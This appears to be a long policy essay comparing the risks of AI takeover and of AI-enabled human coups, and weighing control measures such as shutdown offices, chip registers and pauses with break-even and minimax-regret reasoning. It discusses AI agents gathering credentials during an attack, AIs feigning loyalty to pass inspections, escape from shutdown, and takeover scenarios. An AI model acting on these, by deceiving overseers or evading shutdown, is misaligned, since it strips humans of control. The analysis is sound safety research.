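His 10 per cent comes from a rough multiplication. He thinks it quite likely that a very small number of companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders will use it to increase their influence at least a little. He thinks it less likely than not that a leader would be willing to do something outrageous, such as building in a secret loyalty, and less likely than not that the plan would work technically. Two steps at 40 per cent each give 16 per cent, which he treats as close enough to 10. While explaining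 this, he began to wonder whether the figure should be higher, since a president and a company are separate routes to a coup. If each had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 19 per cent. The result depends heavily on the inputs, since two steps at 25 per cent would give about 6 per cent and two at 60 per cent would give 36 per cent.

There is no past frequency for AI takeover, so people estimate its likelihood from arguments about its parts and from the behaviour of existing systems. That behaviour has been changing faster than surveys have been updated. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked whether at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. Three years later, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were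 collecting access and credentials for the group, which is at least a modest form of the power-seeking that most respondents doubted they would see by 2043. The survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026 was conducted in December 2024, before the attack.

This difference in evidence improves the coup estimates only a little. The historical record constrains the chance of an old-fashioned coup quite tightly, but the part of Davidson's estimate that comes from AI is as conjectural as any estimate of AI takeover. Caplan's figure is even more conjectural, because no totalitarian government has ever ruled the world.

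### How the risks depend on each other

Davidson's two estimates can be added to give a 20 per cent chance of one disaster or the other in the United States only if the two never occur together. Both depend on whether AI does what its operators want. A deliberate AI takeover requires AI that disobeys its operators, whereas a coup that relies on an AI workforce requires the AI to obey at least until the plotters have won.

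Suppose, then, that a president uses AI to seize power and the AI leaves him in charge. This would be evidence that alignment was working, since a misaligned system would have had an excellent opportunity to take over and did not use it. By the same reasoning, AI that its developers cannot control is a poor instrument of tyranny. (This does not apply to shutdown orders, which can fail against an escaped AI and still work against a law-abiding company.)

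Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI will be obedient. If it is, the chance of a lasting human takeover is 15 per cent and the chance of an AI takeover is 1 per cent. If it isn't, those chances are 2 per cent and 35 per cent. Overall, each risk is about 11 per cent. Now suppose better research raises the chance of obedience to 80 per cent. The risk of AI takeover falls to about 8 per cent, but the risk of human takeover rises to more than 12 per cent. Alignment research still does far more good than harm in this example, but the higher risk of human takeover offsets part of the benefit.

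Davidson doubts that solving alignment would make coups much more likely, because a president could carry out a coup even if the AI was only pretending to be loyal. On this view, alignment affects who is in charge after a coup more than whether the coup happens. It would make coups more likely mainly if everyone knew that alignment was unsolved and then learned that it had been solved.

Fear of misalignment could still restrain some plotters. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life. Even if he were 95 per cent sure of his system's loyalty, the remaining chance of helping an AI to take over would be a large risk to take for more power. Davidson accepted that a company worried about misalignment would hesitate to rush its AI into the armed forces, a step that a coup would probably require. He thought this protection was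 limited because companies might deploy their systems widely anyway.

A coup that seemed to succeed would also be weaker evidence of alignment than it first appears. A misaligned AI might keep a human leader in place because foreign governments would rather deal with a person. If the AI were certain to discard him eventually, he would be a figurehead, and forecasters would have to decide whether to count the coup as a human takeover or an AI takeover. The coup would also show that the country had failed to secure its AI systems or test them properly, which would leave it more exposed to misaligned AI as well.

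Attempting a coup could itself make AI takeover more likely by creating conditions that favor a misaligned AI. A plotter would have reason to train his AI to hide its loyalties and pass inspections, and to put it in charge of weapons before anyone had checked it carefully. He could hardly ask people to supervise it, since most of them would oppose the coup. He might also follow the AI's advice without understanding it.

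Both disasters could therefore happen in the same country, most likely with the coup first. An obedient system might put a dictator in power and a more capable successor might then escape his control, or the first system might never have been loyal. The two disasters could also happen in different countries, particularly if a coup in one made its rivals race to build stronger AI. A dictator who had eliminated his domestic competitors would have less need to hurry, but he could slow down safely only if he were well ahead of other states.

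Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can scheme successfully on their own. A company could use a million capable AI systems to work out how a new model should behave to pass each test. A model scheming alone would have to work this out without practice. If he is right, the danger from people could arrive somewhat earlier, even if the overall probabilities are similar.

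### Changes in risk

People who design control infrastructure can make progress without settling these overall probabilities, because they most need to know how much a particular measure would change each one. Nitzberg, for example, proposes that every data-centre chip should stop unless it receives a message from the authorities each minute. Someone who puts the probability of AI takeover at 40 per cent might still reject this proposal if she thought a capable AI would steal the means of sending the message. She might expect the measure to lower the risk of AI takeover by only a tenth of a percentage point and raise the risk of dictatorship by two points. Someone who considers AI takeover much less likely might support independent testing of models because he expects it to reduce both risks.

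The overall level of a risk limits how much any measure can reduce it. If LeCun is right that the risk of AI takeover is effectively zero, no measure can reduce it noticeably, and protection against it would not justify even a slight increase in the risk of tyranny. A measure that removes a fifth of the risk lowers it by eight percentage points if the initial estimate is 40 per cent, but by only 0.2 points if the estimate is 1 per cent. Disagreements this large matter less for measures that lower both risks.

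Saeri and colleagues come closest to measuring changes in risk. Their experts estimated each risk twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, then assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under the second assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points for misalignment, to 9 per cent, and by 7 points for power centralisation, to 11 per cent. One panellist called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because those who develop AI are often in the best position to profit from it.

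The one-point difference between the two reductions means very little. The 95 per cent confidence interval for power centralisation without new efforts runs from 12 to 25 per cent. Experts gave figures only for the risks they knew about, so the two averages may reflect different people. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept their description of the safeguards short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have pictured compulsory audits, and another the kind of central authority that people who fear overseers want to prevent. The panel expected both risks to fall together, which is somewhat reassuring, but an average over unnamed policies cannot show whether a chip register or a shutdown law would lower one risk while raising the other.

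A measure's effect also depends on what would happen without it. Davidson thinks that putting all advanced AI development into one government project would create a higher risk of a coup than having several well-regulated projects. He also thinks that a very carefully designed single project could be safer than the present arrangement, because so little now restrains the leaders of AI companies. A forecaster asked about "centralisation" therefore has to guess what the alternative is if the question doesn't state it.

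Better questions would compare one measure with one alternative. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States by 2040 if Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act and if it does not, then do the same for AI takeover. Congress is more likely to pass such a law after a frightening incident, so the risks might look higher with the law even if it helped. Assuming the same incidents in both cases would remove some of this bias.

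Nobody could score those forecasts for many years, and after a takeover there might be nobody left to score them. Forecasters could build a track record on smaller events, such as whether officials issue a shutdown order that a court later finds unlawful, or whether a company stops an escaped system within a day. That record would show whether they understood how a particular power worked in practice, though a good record would not prove that they could predict a coup or a takeover. Understanding how a power works in practice matters more for designing it than another survey of the chance of extinction.

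## Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Forecasters who agreed on every probability could still disagree about control infrastructure, because they might differ on whether a human takeover would be as bad as an AI takeover. Suppose a measure would lower the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point and raise the chance of a human takeover by two. The measure does more harm than good if the two outcomes are equally bad, but its benefit is five times its harm if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad.

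Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans toward the view that a human takeover would be worse. Many people who worry about misaligned AI assume the opposite, that even an unpleasant human ruler would be better than a machine with its own aims. Forethought, which published the essay in January 2025 and revised it that May, calls it a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

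### The average AI and the average person

Davidson begins by comparing an AI and a person chosen at random. He thinks current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people, and he attributes this to how each learned to behave. Evolution favored selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it. People still learn during their lives that a well-timed lie can benefit them, since others can punish only what they notice. Developers choose what to reward an AI for, and can monitor its actions and even its thinking much more closely than people can monitor each other. They also reward it for kindness far more often than anyone rewards a person.

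He doesn't conclude that such an AI would avoid seeking power. He also worries that as systems become superhuman, developers will increasingly reward them by mistake for work that only looks good.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter objects that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training, whatever it wanted, until it had a chance to take over. If so, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of its aims. Another commenter asks what evidence supports this objection, and argues that if Claude's kindness is only a mask, Claude should turn nasty when tricked into believing it controls the world. The first commenter concedes that the current Claude would probably stay in character, but thinks nobody can predict how a much more capable successor would behave from the character today's model plays.

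One reader collected experiments in which language models played games that test cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for human players. However, GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent who had betrayed it once, and in a game about donations, successive generations of GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to help one another. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The same reader points out that they had no money at stake, so people playing for no money might have been more generous too.

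Davidson's own main reservation is that training is changing. He expects future systems to learn mostly by completing tasks that a computer scores automatically, which would teach them to make steady progress and avoid anything the task doesn't require. The agents that attacked Hugging Face match this concern well, since they were trying to satisfy an automated scorer. Davidson thinks an AI trained this way might waste large parts of the future if it took over, but he still expects it would create a lot that people value, because some of its training would have rewarded kindness. He suggests training coding AIs in a simulated company, where they deal with colleagues and customers and people sometimes assess how considerately they behave.

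### Who would actually seize power?

Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover depends on the values of the people and AI systems that would seize power if they could. Only some would, and they probably have worse values than the rest, so comparing the average person with the average AI system doesn't answer the question.

Davidson illustrates this with a graph of two bell curves. As an example with invented numbers, suppose every person and every AI has a score for how good its values are by human standards. People average 50, and about two-thirds of them score between 40 and 60. AI systems average 60, but nobody knows much about what they will want, so about two-thirds of them score between 30 and 90. Suppose also that anyone who scores below 30 would seize power. That includes about 2 per cent of people, who average 26, and about 16 per cent of AI systems, which average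 14. An AI that seizes power therefore has worse values, on average, than a person who does, even though AI systems score higher overall. Learning that an AI has taken over lowers the estimate of its values by 46 points, compared with 24 for a person.

This result depends on how much people vary. If their scores were as widely spread as those of AI systems, the people scoring below 30 would average about 12, slightly worse than the AI systems. Davidson thinks people vary enormously in how moral they are. He expects a usurper to show the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness.

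He then corrects the graph, because bad values are only part of what makes someone seize power. An agent that judges every act by its results has a reason to seize power whatever its aims. It holds back mainly if it also respects the law, other people's property and their freedom, or if it is corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown. An AI takeover would therefore mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible. They might still have given it fairly good aims. For example, an AI that cared deeply about curing disease might push aside governments that slowed it down.

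In the invented example, suppose an AI seizes power when its corrigibility, rather than its values, is in the bottom 16 per cent. If the correlation between corrigibility and good values is only 0.3, the average AI that takes over scores about 46 for its values instead of 14. The same correction should also raise the average score of human usurpers, because a well-meaning zealot may despise legal limits too. It raises the AI average more only if lawlessness and cruelty go together more often in people than incorrigibility and bad values do in AIs, as Davidson's expectation about the dark triad implies.

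Which human would take over also depends on how they got hold of the AI. Another commenter points out that if a company secures its best models badly, they may end up with someone able and willing to break into a large corporation or the US government. With good security, the remaining candidates would be less ruthless. So a safeguard can change how bad a human takeover would be, as well as how likely it is.

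Davidson argues that even ruthless people often mistreat others because it is useful, and that a secure world leader with enormous wealth would have less to gain from it. But he thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make catastrophic mistakes, for example in handling threats from rivals. He considers this difference very important, though he grants that a ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well. AI therefore has this advantage only if human rulers ignore their AI advisers, as vain rulers might.

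Overall, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. At least one reader of the same arguments thought, with significant uncertainty, that a human takeover would be better on average. They can disagree because the essay never weights its considerations.

### Aims that nobody chose

Davidson's case depends on AI systems having goals that people can at least recognise as good. He expects this because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI learn, so an AI that people have tried to make good will probably pursue something close to what they meant. But in the January version he conceded that an AI was more likely than a human to have very alien values and do nothing worthwhile with its power.

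Davidson's most direct critic on LessWrong replied that AI systems often acquire aims their trainers never intended. For example, one network trained to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Another commenter pointed out that this doesn't quite answer Davidson, because a ruler is an ordinary human concept. The critic agreed, but expected the aims of more complex systems to be harder to put into words, and admitted that this was only an intuition. There is some evidence for it, since when researchers replace a small part of a network with a component that does what they think that part does, the replacement doesn't work well.

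Even if Davidson is right about concepts, the exchange leaves him with a serious problem, because an AI can want something people have a word for and still want the wrong thing. An AI that filled the planet with measuring rulers would be no better for people because they had a word for rulers.

The commenter evhub argued that Davidson's view is correct if alignment is easy and incorrect if it is hard. He expected alignment to become harder as developers relied more on rewarding results. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment affected how bad a takeover would be, or only how likely. The answer was that it affects both, because it influences both the AI's goals and whether the AI rebels. Another participant added that, if alignment is hard, a takeover reveals little about the AI's values, because he would already have expected them to be bad.

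For someone designing safeguards, the AI takeovers that people could prevent may be more relevant than the average takeover. According to one reply, effort spent on alignment changes the outcome mainly in borderline cases, where developers just barely succeed or just barely fail. An AI that developers almost aligned is more likely to have kept some human values than one that nobody came close to aligning. Preventable AI takeovers therefore look somewhat less terrible than AI takeovers in general, which weakens the case for accepting a large risk of tyranny to prevent them.

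### Extinction or lasting tyranny

Davidson's critic also argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to end in extinction, because almost no competent human wants everyone dead. People generally want something from other people, such as love or fear, which they cannot get if nobody else exists.

A reply questioned how much we can learn from history about this, since no human has ever held such complete power. Conquerors usually had practical reasons to get along with some people. Hitler protected his inner circle while pursuing genocide because he still needed its cooperation. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth at will, including with AI, he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity. The same person expected AI companions to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than people, so even a lonely dictator might not keep many people alive. The critic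 guessed that most rulers would still want human company.

Extinction isn't certain after an AI takeover either. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance of billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, rather than 99. It estimates that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is roughly $100, so an AI that cared about us even slightly might let us live. The more plausible danger is that it would wreck our habitat by developing the planet as fast as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much worse outcome.

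The strongest reason to fear a human ruler more than an AI is that people hurt one another out of sadism, revenge, envy or religious conviction. Few of the aims an AI might have include suffering as an end in itself, so an indifferent AI might kill everyone without wanting anybody to suffer. Some people would prefer that to living under a ruler who wanted to torment them. But an AI with partly correct aims might keep people alive without caring whether their lives were worth living, or lock them up and drug them into permanent bliss. One LessWrong commenter thinks that aims exactly opposite to ours are about as likely as aligned ones, though he considers both very unlikely.

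People have some chance of recovering from a takeover unless it drives them extinct. A human ruler might die or have a change of heart, and he is likely to care about at least some of the things other people care about. When a participant suggested this, another replied that the ruler would ask his AI how to cement his power. That is a good reply, since AI might extend his life and protect him from assassins. But he would still be easier to influence or outlive than an AI vastly more capable than anyone around it.

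Over the very long term, much depends on what the new ruler does with the rest of the universe. One participant argued that power-hungry people rarely care about galaxies they will never see, so most of the universe might turn out well and only the part near the dictator would be terrible. That seems too hopeful, because a dictator might impose his political ideals everywhere. He might also, as someone replied, send out machines to gather all the matter they could reach so that he could live as long as physics allows.

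### How moral views rank the outcomes

People who agreed about all these facts could still rank the takeovers differently.

| What someone cares about most | Takeover that looks worse | What could change the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival | AI | A dictator who replaces people with AI |
| Avoiding extreme suffering | Human | An AI that keeps people alive in misery |
| Keeping a chance of recovery | AI | A dictator who becomes almost impossible to kill or persuade |
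| Total value over the long term | Unclear | What the AI wants, and whether the lives of AI minds count |
| Freedom from illegitimate rule | Neither | A ruler, human or AI, who governs with people's consent |

The last row uses the same idea of domination as Bales. On one view he discusses, a ruler dominates people if he is able to control them illegitimately, even if he never does. A gentle dictator and a gentle AI would then wrong people in much the same way. Bales also notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it. An AI that overthrew a tyrant might do less harm than one that overthrew an elected government, and might even do some good.

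Another example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on the worst cases. Let a flourishing future be worth 100 and an empty world 0. Suppose an AI takeover has an even chance of causing extinction and otherwise leaves a world worth 30, for an average of 15. Suppose a human takeover has a 90 per cent chance of producing a world worth 30 and a 10 per cent chance of producing one full of deliberate suffering. No experiment could determine what value to give the cruel world. If it counts as −50, the human takeover averages 22 and is better than the AI takeover. If it counts as −200, the human takeover averages 7 and is worse. The ranking switches at −120, where the cruel world is slightly further below an empty one than a flourishing world is above it.

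Someone plotting a coup could also misuse the claim that a human takeover would be less bad than an AI takeover. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. Anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover above 10 per cent could then conclude that a coup certain to prevent it was worthwhile. But no coup would be certain to prevent an AI takeover, and attempting a coup could make it more likely.

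### Why ordinary abuse weighs less

Davidson compares a world ruled by one person with a world ruled by one group of AI systems. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. A human takeover of the whole world would require AI that is comparably powerful and also obedient.

Most abuse of control infrastructure would be much less serious than a takeover. An official might suspend one company's licence as a favour to its rival, or use a compute register to find out who supplies a critic with compute. The victims might lose money, work or privacy, but courts and voters could still correct many of these wrongs. When the Defense Department tried to punish Anthropic, a judge blocked the measures within weeks, although another court later allowed part of them.

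The officials involved would also be more ordinary than Davidson's usurper. Seizing the world would take exceptional ambition, but an official might misuse a shutdown order merely out of anger or because of a difficult election. The selection argument therefore hardly applies to them, and a government could not prevent most abuse just by keeping psychopaths out of office.

For design, this means that the frequency of abuse can be a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a national shutdown law leads to six wrongful orders over thirty years, each closing a company's service for a month before a court reverses it. Suppose the law also lowers the chance of an AI takeover by a tenth of a percentage point, and that a takeover has an even chance of killing four billion people. The law would then save two million lives on average. Most people would accept six wrongful closures in return, whatever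 they thought of Davidson's essay. They might reasonably distrust the calculation, though, because they could see the closures but couldn't measure the reduction in risk.

If the law also raised the chance of a permanent world dictatorship by a tenth of a percentage point, the closures would hardly matter. The choice would depend on how bad that dictatorship would be compared with rule by AI, which is the question Davidson asks. His comparison therefore matters most for measures that could help somebody gain complete control, such as a single authority over every advanced chip, and much less for a rule that companies must be able to switch off their own servers.

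Small abuses can still lead to larger ones, and some are harder to reverse than they look. An election held while a service was shut down will not be rerun when the service reopens a month later. Designers should therefore ask whether an abuse would weaken the people who could correct it. An official who wrongly shuts down a games company's chatbot does not make it harder for journalists to investigate or judges to intervene. Shutting down the AI tools of newspapers that are investigating him, even for a week, would make it easier for him to commit further abuses.

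## How can a design be chosen when the probabilities are disputed?

A legislature may have to vote on a shutdown law long before its members agree how likely an AI takeover is or how bad a dictatorship would be. The members can still narrow their disagreement by working out what each of them would have to believe for the law to be worthwhile. Economists, statisticians and long-term planners have developed methods for such decisions, but people who apply different methods to the same facts can choose different designs.

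### The break-even rule

A measure is worth building if the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than the harm it is expected to cause:

(fall in misalignment risk × loss from misaligned AI) > (rise in abuse-of-oversight risk × loss from abuse)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a national shutdown office would lower the chance of an AI takeover by 3 percentage points and raise the chance that an overseer gains lasting illegitimate power by 2 points. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should support the office. To oppose it, they would have to think the overseer's gaining such power is more than 1.5 times (3 ÷ 2) as bad as an AI takeover.

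Now suppose the law also requires a judge to approve each order. This makes the office a little slower, so the office lowers the chance of an AI takeover by only 2.7 percentage points, but it raises the chance of abuse by only 1 point. Abuse would now have to be more than 2.7 times as bad as a takeover to justify rejecting the office.

The same rule applies to the judge's approval alone, which reduces protection against AI by 0.3 points and removes 1 point of abuse. It is worth adding if abuse is at least 0.3 times as bad as an AI takeover. So anyone who thinks abuse is between 0.3 and 2.7 times as bad should prefer an office with a judge to an office without one or no office at all. Two people could therefore vote for the same bill even if they disagree about whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover.

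They may still disagree about how much the office would change each risk. Suppose one of them thinks it would lower the chance of an AI takeover by only 0.2 points, because a capable AI would already have copied itself elsewhere. She would then reject the office if she thought abuse was more than 0.2 times as bad as a takeover. They would then know that they disagree about whether shutdown orders work. They should also count wrongful closures and permanent dictatorship separately, since no single figure for "abuse" could describe both.

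### Three designs in two worlds

People who cannot agree on how the risks would change can instead ask how each design would perform in two possible worlds. In the misaligned-AI world, an AI system tries to take over. In the abusive-overseer world, the people in charge try to gain or keep illegitimate power. The table gives invented losses for three designs, with higher numbers worse. The two columns on the right show regret, or how much worse a design does than the best available design in the same world.

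| Design | Loss, misaligned-AI world | Loss, abusive-overseer world | Regret, misaligned-AI world | Regret, abusive-overseer world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No infrastructure | 100 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| One holder | 40 | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| Several holders | 55 | 35 | 15 | 15 |

An abusive ruler would still do some damage without AI control infrastructure. A single holder of the controls can act quickly against an AI, but also against critics. Several holders who must agree are slower, but any of them can refuse to take part in an abuse.

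If p is the probability of the misaligned-AI world, the expected loss is 20 + 80p with no infrastructure, 80 − 40p with one holder and 35 + 20p with several holders. The design with several holders has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone who puts p at 0.3 and someone who puts it at 0.7 should therefore choose the same design.

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret across possible worlds is smallest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an action's largest regret as its maximum distance from the best choice. Here the largest regrets are 60, 60 and 15, so the rule also favours several holders, and nobody has to state a probability. Climate researchers use the rule too. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies for cutting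 emissions by their largest regret, and also tries choosing by average regret.

### When joint decisions come too late

Suppose an escaped AI would spread before several holders could agree to stop it, so that the loss from having several holders in the misaligned-AI world is 90 instead of 55. The expected loss from this design is then 35 + 55p. Having no infrastructure is better whenever p is below 0.6, and having one holder is better whenever p is above about 0.47. These ranges cover every value of p, so having several holders never has the lowest expected loss. But its largest regret is 50, compared with 60 for each alternative, so someone using minimax regret would still choose it.

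The two rules lead to different choices because expected loss takes account of how a design does in both worlds, whereas minimax regret considers only its worst shortfall. The design with one holder falls short by 60 in one world and by nothing in the other, while the design with several holders falls short by 50 and 15. If the worlds are equally likely, the average shortfall is 30 for one holder, 30 for no infrastructure and 32.5 for several holders.

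If a country chose its design by lottery, with a four-in-five chance of no infrastructure and a one-in-five chance of one holder, its average loss would be 88 in the misaligned-AI world and 32 in the abusive-overseer world. With several holders, the losses would be 90 and 35, so no value of p can make that design best on average. But the country would have to keep whichever design it drew, so its people might reasonably care more about the largest shortfall than the average one.

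Minimax regret can make a poor design look acceptable. The several-holders design has the lowest expected loss for some values of p as long as its loss in the misaligned-AI world is below 85. Someone using minimax regret would keep choosing it until that loss reached 100. At 100, it would be no better than having no infrastructure if AI systems rebelled, and worse if an overseer turned abusive.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the revised example the worst losses are 100, 80 and 90, so someone using maximin would choose one holder. A legislator who asks for "the cautious option" should therefore say which rule she means.

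The result of minimax regret can also depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose a court ruled that the government must build some infrastructure. This would remove the option of building none, leaving several holders as the best available design in the abusive-overseer world. The largest regret for one holder would fall from 60 to 45, while the largest regret for several holders would stay at 50, so the choice would switch to one holder. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the decision, which is a serious weakness when some of those people might want the power for themselves.

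*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) mentions other faults that the statistician L. J. Savage found in minimax regret. It gives a view the same weight whether one person or a million hold it, and an unlikely disaster can dominate the decision. The rule is useful for finding a compromise between people who refuse to discuss probabilities, but it shouldn't replace evidence about those probabilities.

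### What two worlds leave out

The example omits a world in which neither fear comes true. Suppose such a world has a 90 per cent chance, and infrastructure would cause only expense and delay there, for a loss of 10 with one holder and 12 with several. The two dangerous worlds split the remaining probability equally. With the original invented losses, building no infrastructure now has an expected loss of 6, compared with about 15 for either alternative. Minimax regret takes no account of the 90 per cent chance that neither fear comes true. It still favours several holders, because their largest regret is still 15, compared with 60 for each of the other options.

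The example also leaves out a world with both dangers, although one could lead to the other. It assumes that p stays the same whatever people build, but an office with sole power to stop AI might attract people who would abuse it, making the abusive-overseer world more likely. A loss of 40 could also be an average of many complete successes and a few catastrophes.

### Searching for the conditions in which a design fails

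Lempert, Popper and Bankes worked at the RAND Corporation on what they call deep uncertainty, in which people do not know or cannot agree on how the world works, how likely various outcomes are, or how to value them. The dispute over AI control involves all three. Their method, robust decision making, considers probabilities last. Analysts use a computer to generate many possible futures and measure each strategy's regret in them. They take a strategy that does reasonably well in most futures, search for those in which it fails, try to improve it, and then search again.

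They demonstrated it on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. One strategy, No Increase, would stop pollution per unit of output from rising after 2010. It looked good until a computer search, started from 500 random points, found a future in which it crippled the economies of poorer countries, because cutting pollution there cost about ten times what it had in the past. The researchers then tested Safety Valve, which had the same target but relaxed it if the yearly cost exceeded 1 per cent of national income. Another search found a future in which this strategy also failed, because people were extremely vulnerable to pollution and the relaxed target let it grow until waves of epidemics followed.

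The researchers considered likelihood only at this point. Safety Valve had high regret in 51 of 2,278 plausible futures. They calculated that policymakers should switch to the best alternative only if they thought each of those 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 51 a combined probability of almost a fifth. People who could never agree on a probability for every future might still agree on whether this combined probability was above or below a fifth.

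For control infrastructure, an analyst could vary how fast an escaped AI spreads, how many of its servers officials can find, how long the holders of the shutdown power take to agree, and whether the courts are still independent. A single holder would fail in futures where a faction captures the office. Several holders would fail where the AI spreads faster than they can meet, or where one of them is protecting the dangerous system. The design could let one holder act alone briefly, with the order lapsing unless the others confirm it. The MIRI draft treaty gives the head of its technical body such a power for thirty days. Further search would probably find futures in which a holder could use those thirty days to win an election by shutting down the opposition's AI tools, and the designers might then allow three days instead.

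Lempert and colleagues presented their results as a demonstration, and acknowledged that with more time, the RAND experts they consulted could have thought of surprises that defeated Safety Valve. They consider leaving out an important future a worse mistake than including an impossible one. This matters even more for AI, because nobody has decades of data on takeovers to build a model from.

A control system also differs from a pollution policy in that a plotter or a misaligned AI could study it and try to bring about the conditions in which it fails. If a design failed in only 51 of 2,278 futures but a capable opponent could cause one of the 51, the small proportion would offer little reassurance. Designers should therefore consider how hard each failure would be to bring about, as well as how often it occurs in a sample.

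### The value of waiting

A government that doesn't know which danger is greater might do best to wait for more evidence. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to environmental policy, explains when waiting is worthwhile. If farmers put off clearing a forest, they can still clear it later, but nobody can restore a cleared forest after learning that a valuable plant grew there. Quasi-option value is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Delay achieves nothing unless the decision-maker is uncertain and useful evidence will arrive.

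In climate policy, both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, or to reverse the damage done while they study the problem. Control infrastructure raises the same difficulty, because a government may be unable to dismantle an agency it has built, or to build one after a takeover has begun.

The original three designs show how much the delay could matter. Suppose the two dangerous worlds are equally likely. If the government must decide now, several holders is the best choice, with an expected loss of 45. If it can wait a year and will then know which world it is in, it could choose one holder in the misaligned-AI world, for a loss of 40, and no infrastructure in the other, for a loss of 20. Its expected loss would then be 30.

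But if the AI is misaligned, the government might learn this too late to build anything, and suffer a loss of 100. If the chance of being too late is 50 per cent, the average loss from waiting rises to 45, and waiting is no better than building now. At 60 per cent, the average loss from waiting is 48, so the government should build now.

A small preparatory step could change that answer. The government might train inspectors and require companies to report where their largest computing centres are. If this added 5 to the loss in either world but cut the chance of being too late from 60 to 20 per cent, preparing and then waiting would have an average loss of 41, which is lower than for building the shared system now or waiting without preparing. These figures are also invented, and the result depends on a year being enough to learn which world we are in.

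Waiting might not settle the dispute. People can learn about AI while they wait, as they did from the attack on Hugging Face, but they learn less about overseers, because an office that doesn't exist cannot misuse its powers. A small office with limited powers would provide some evidence of how officials behave. But a patient official might use those powers properly until the legislature gave him more, just as a misaligned AI might behave well in training.

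### Building the brakes

Governments could also wait by delaying advanced AI itself, but they would probably need control infrastructure first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* for "building the brakes", so that people can slow AI development if stronger evidence shows they need to. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

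He accepts that a pause has costs, because safe superintelligence might cure diseases and prevent other catastrophes. He assumes that about 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and that civilisation faces a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a pause would be worth continuing if each year lowered misalignment risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size is quite achievable for at least a few years.

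That calculation is for an ideal pause with no side effects. With real pauses, he worries most that international restraint could concentrate power, especially if one country enforced it through military dominance. He thinks that, as people learn more, the case against the available forms of restraint could come to outweigh the case for them, even while significant misalignment risk remains. This could happen because, under the break-even rule, even a large risk doesn't justify a measure that reduces it too little.

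Some people who disagree about whether to pause AI agree that a pause should be possible. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on avoiding extinction distinguishes an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI later, from a halt that might follow. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, made the same distinction to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has written that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI. Anthropic also wrote that it would expect to slow or halt its own work if its closest competitors did too and others could verify it.

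People worried about abusive overseers can object that this option resembles what Bostrom called "turnkey totalitarianism". Someone could seize even an unused off switch, so its abuse-of-oversight risk belongs in the break-even rule from the day the switch is ready.

### Too late to build, too late to remove

The main argument against waiting for clear evidence is that governments may be unable to act by the time it arrives. MIRI's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines events that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect that it will be too late for a proportionate response once the risks and benefits are unmistakable. A government without inspectors or records might then have to choose between doing nothing and seizing every data centre.

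Better algorithms would also weaken controls on chips, as Scher and colleagues warn. Carlsmith calculates that, at about the rate of improvement they cite, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could catch up in about four and a half years. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, but it could speed up if AI systems did the research.

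The opposite worry is that a government will never give up infrastructure it has built. An agency's staff and suppliers will have reasons to defend the infrastructure, and a faction that has captured it will have stronger ones. Carlsmith suggests "sunset clauses", which end a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to win a vote to keep the power, rather than just block a vote to repeal it. This helps against a minority, but not against a faction that controls the legislature or can manufacture an emergency just before the date.

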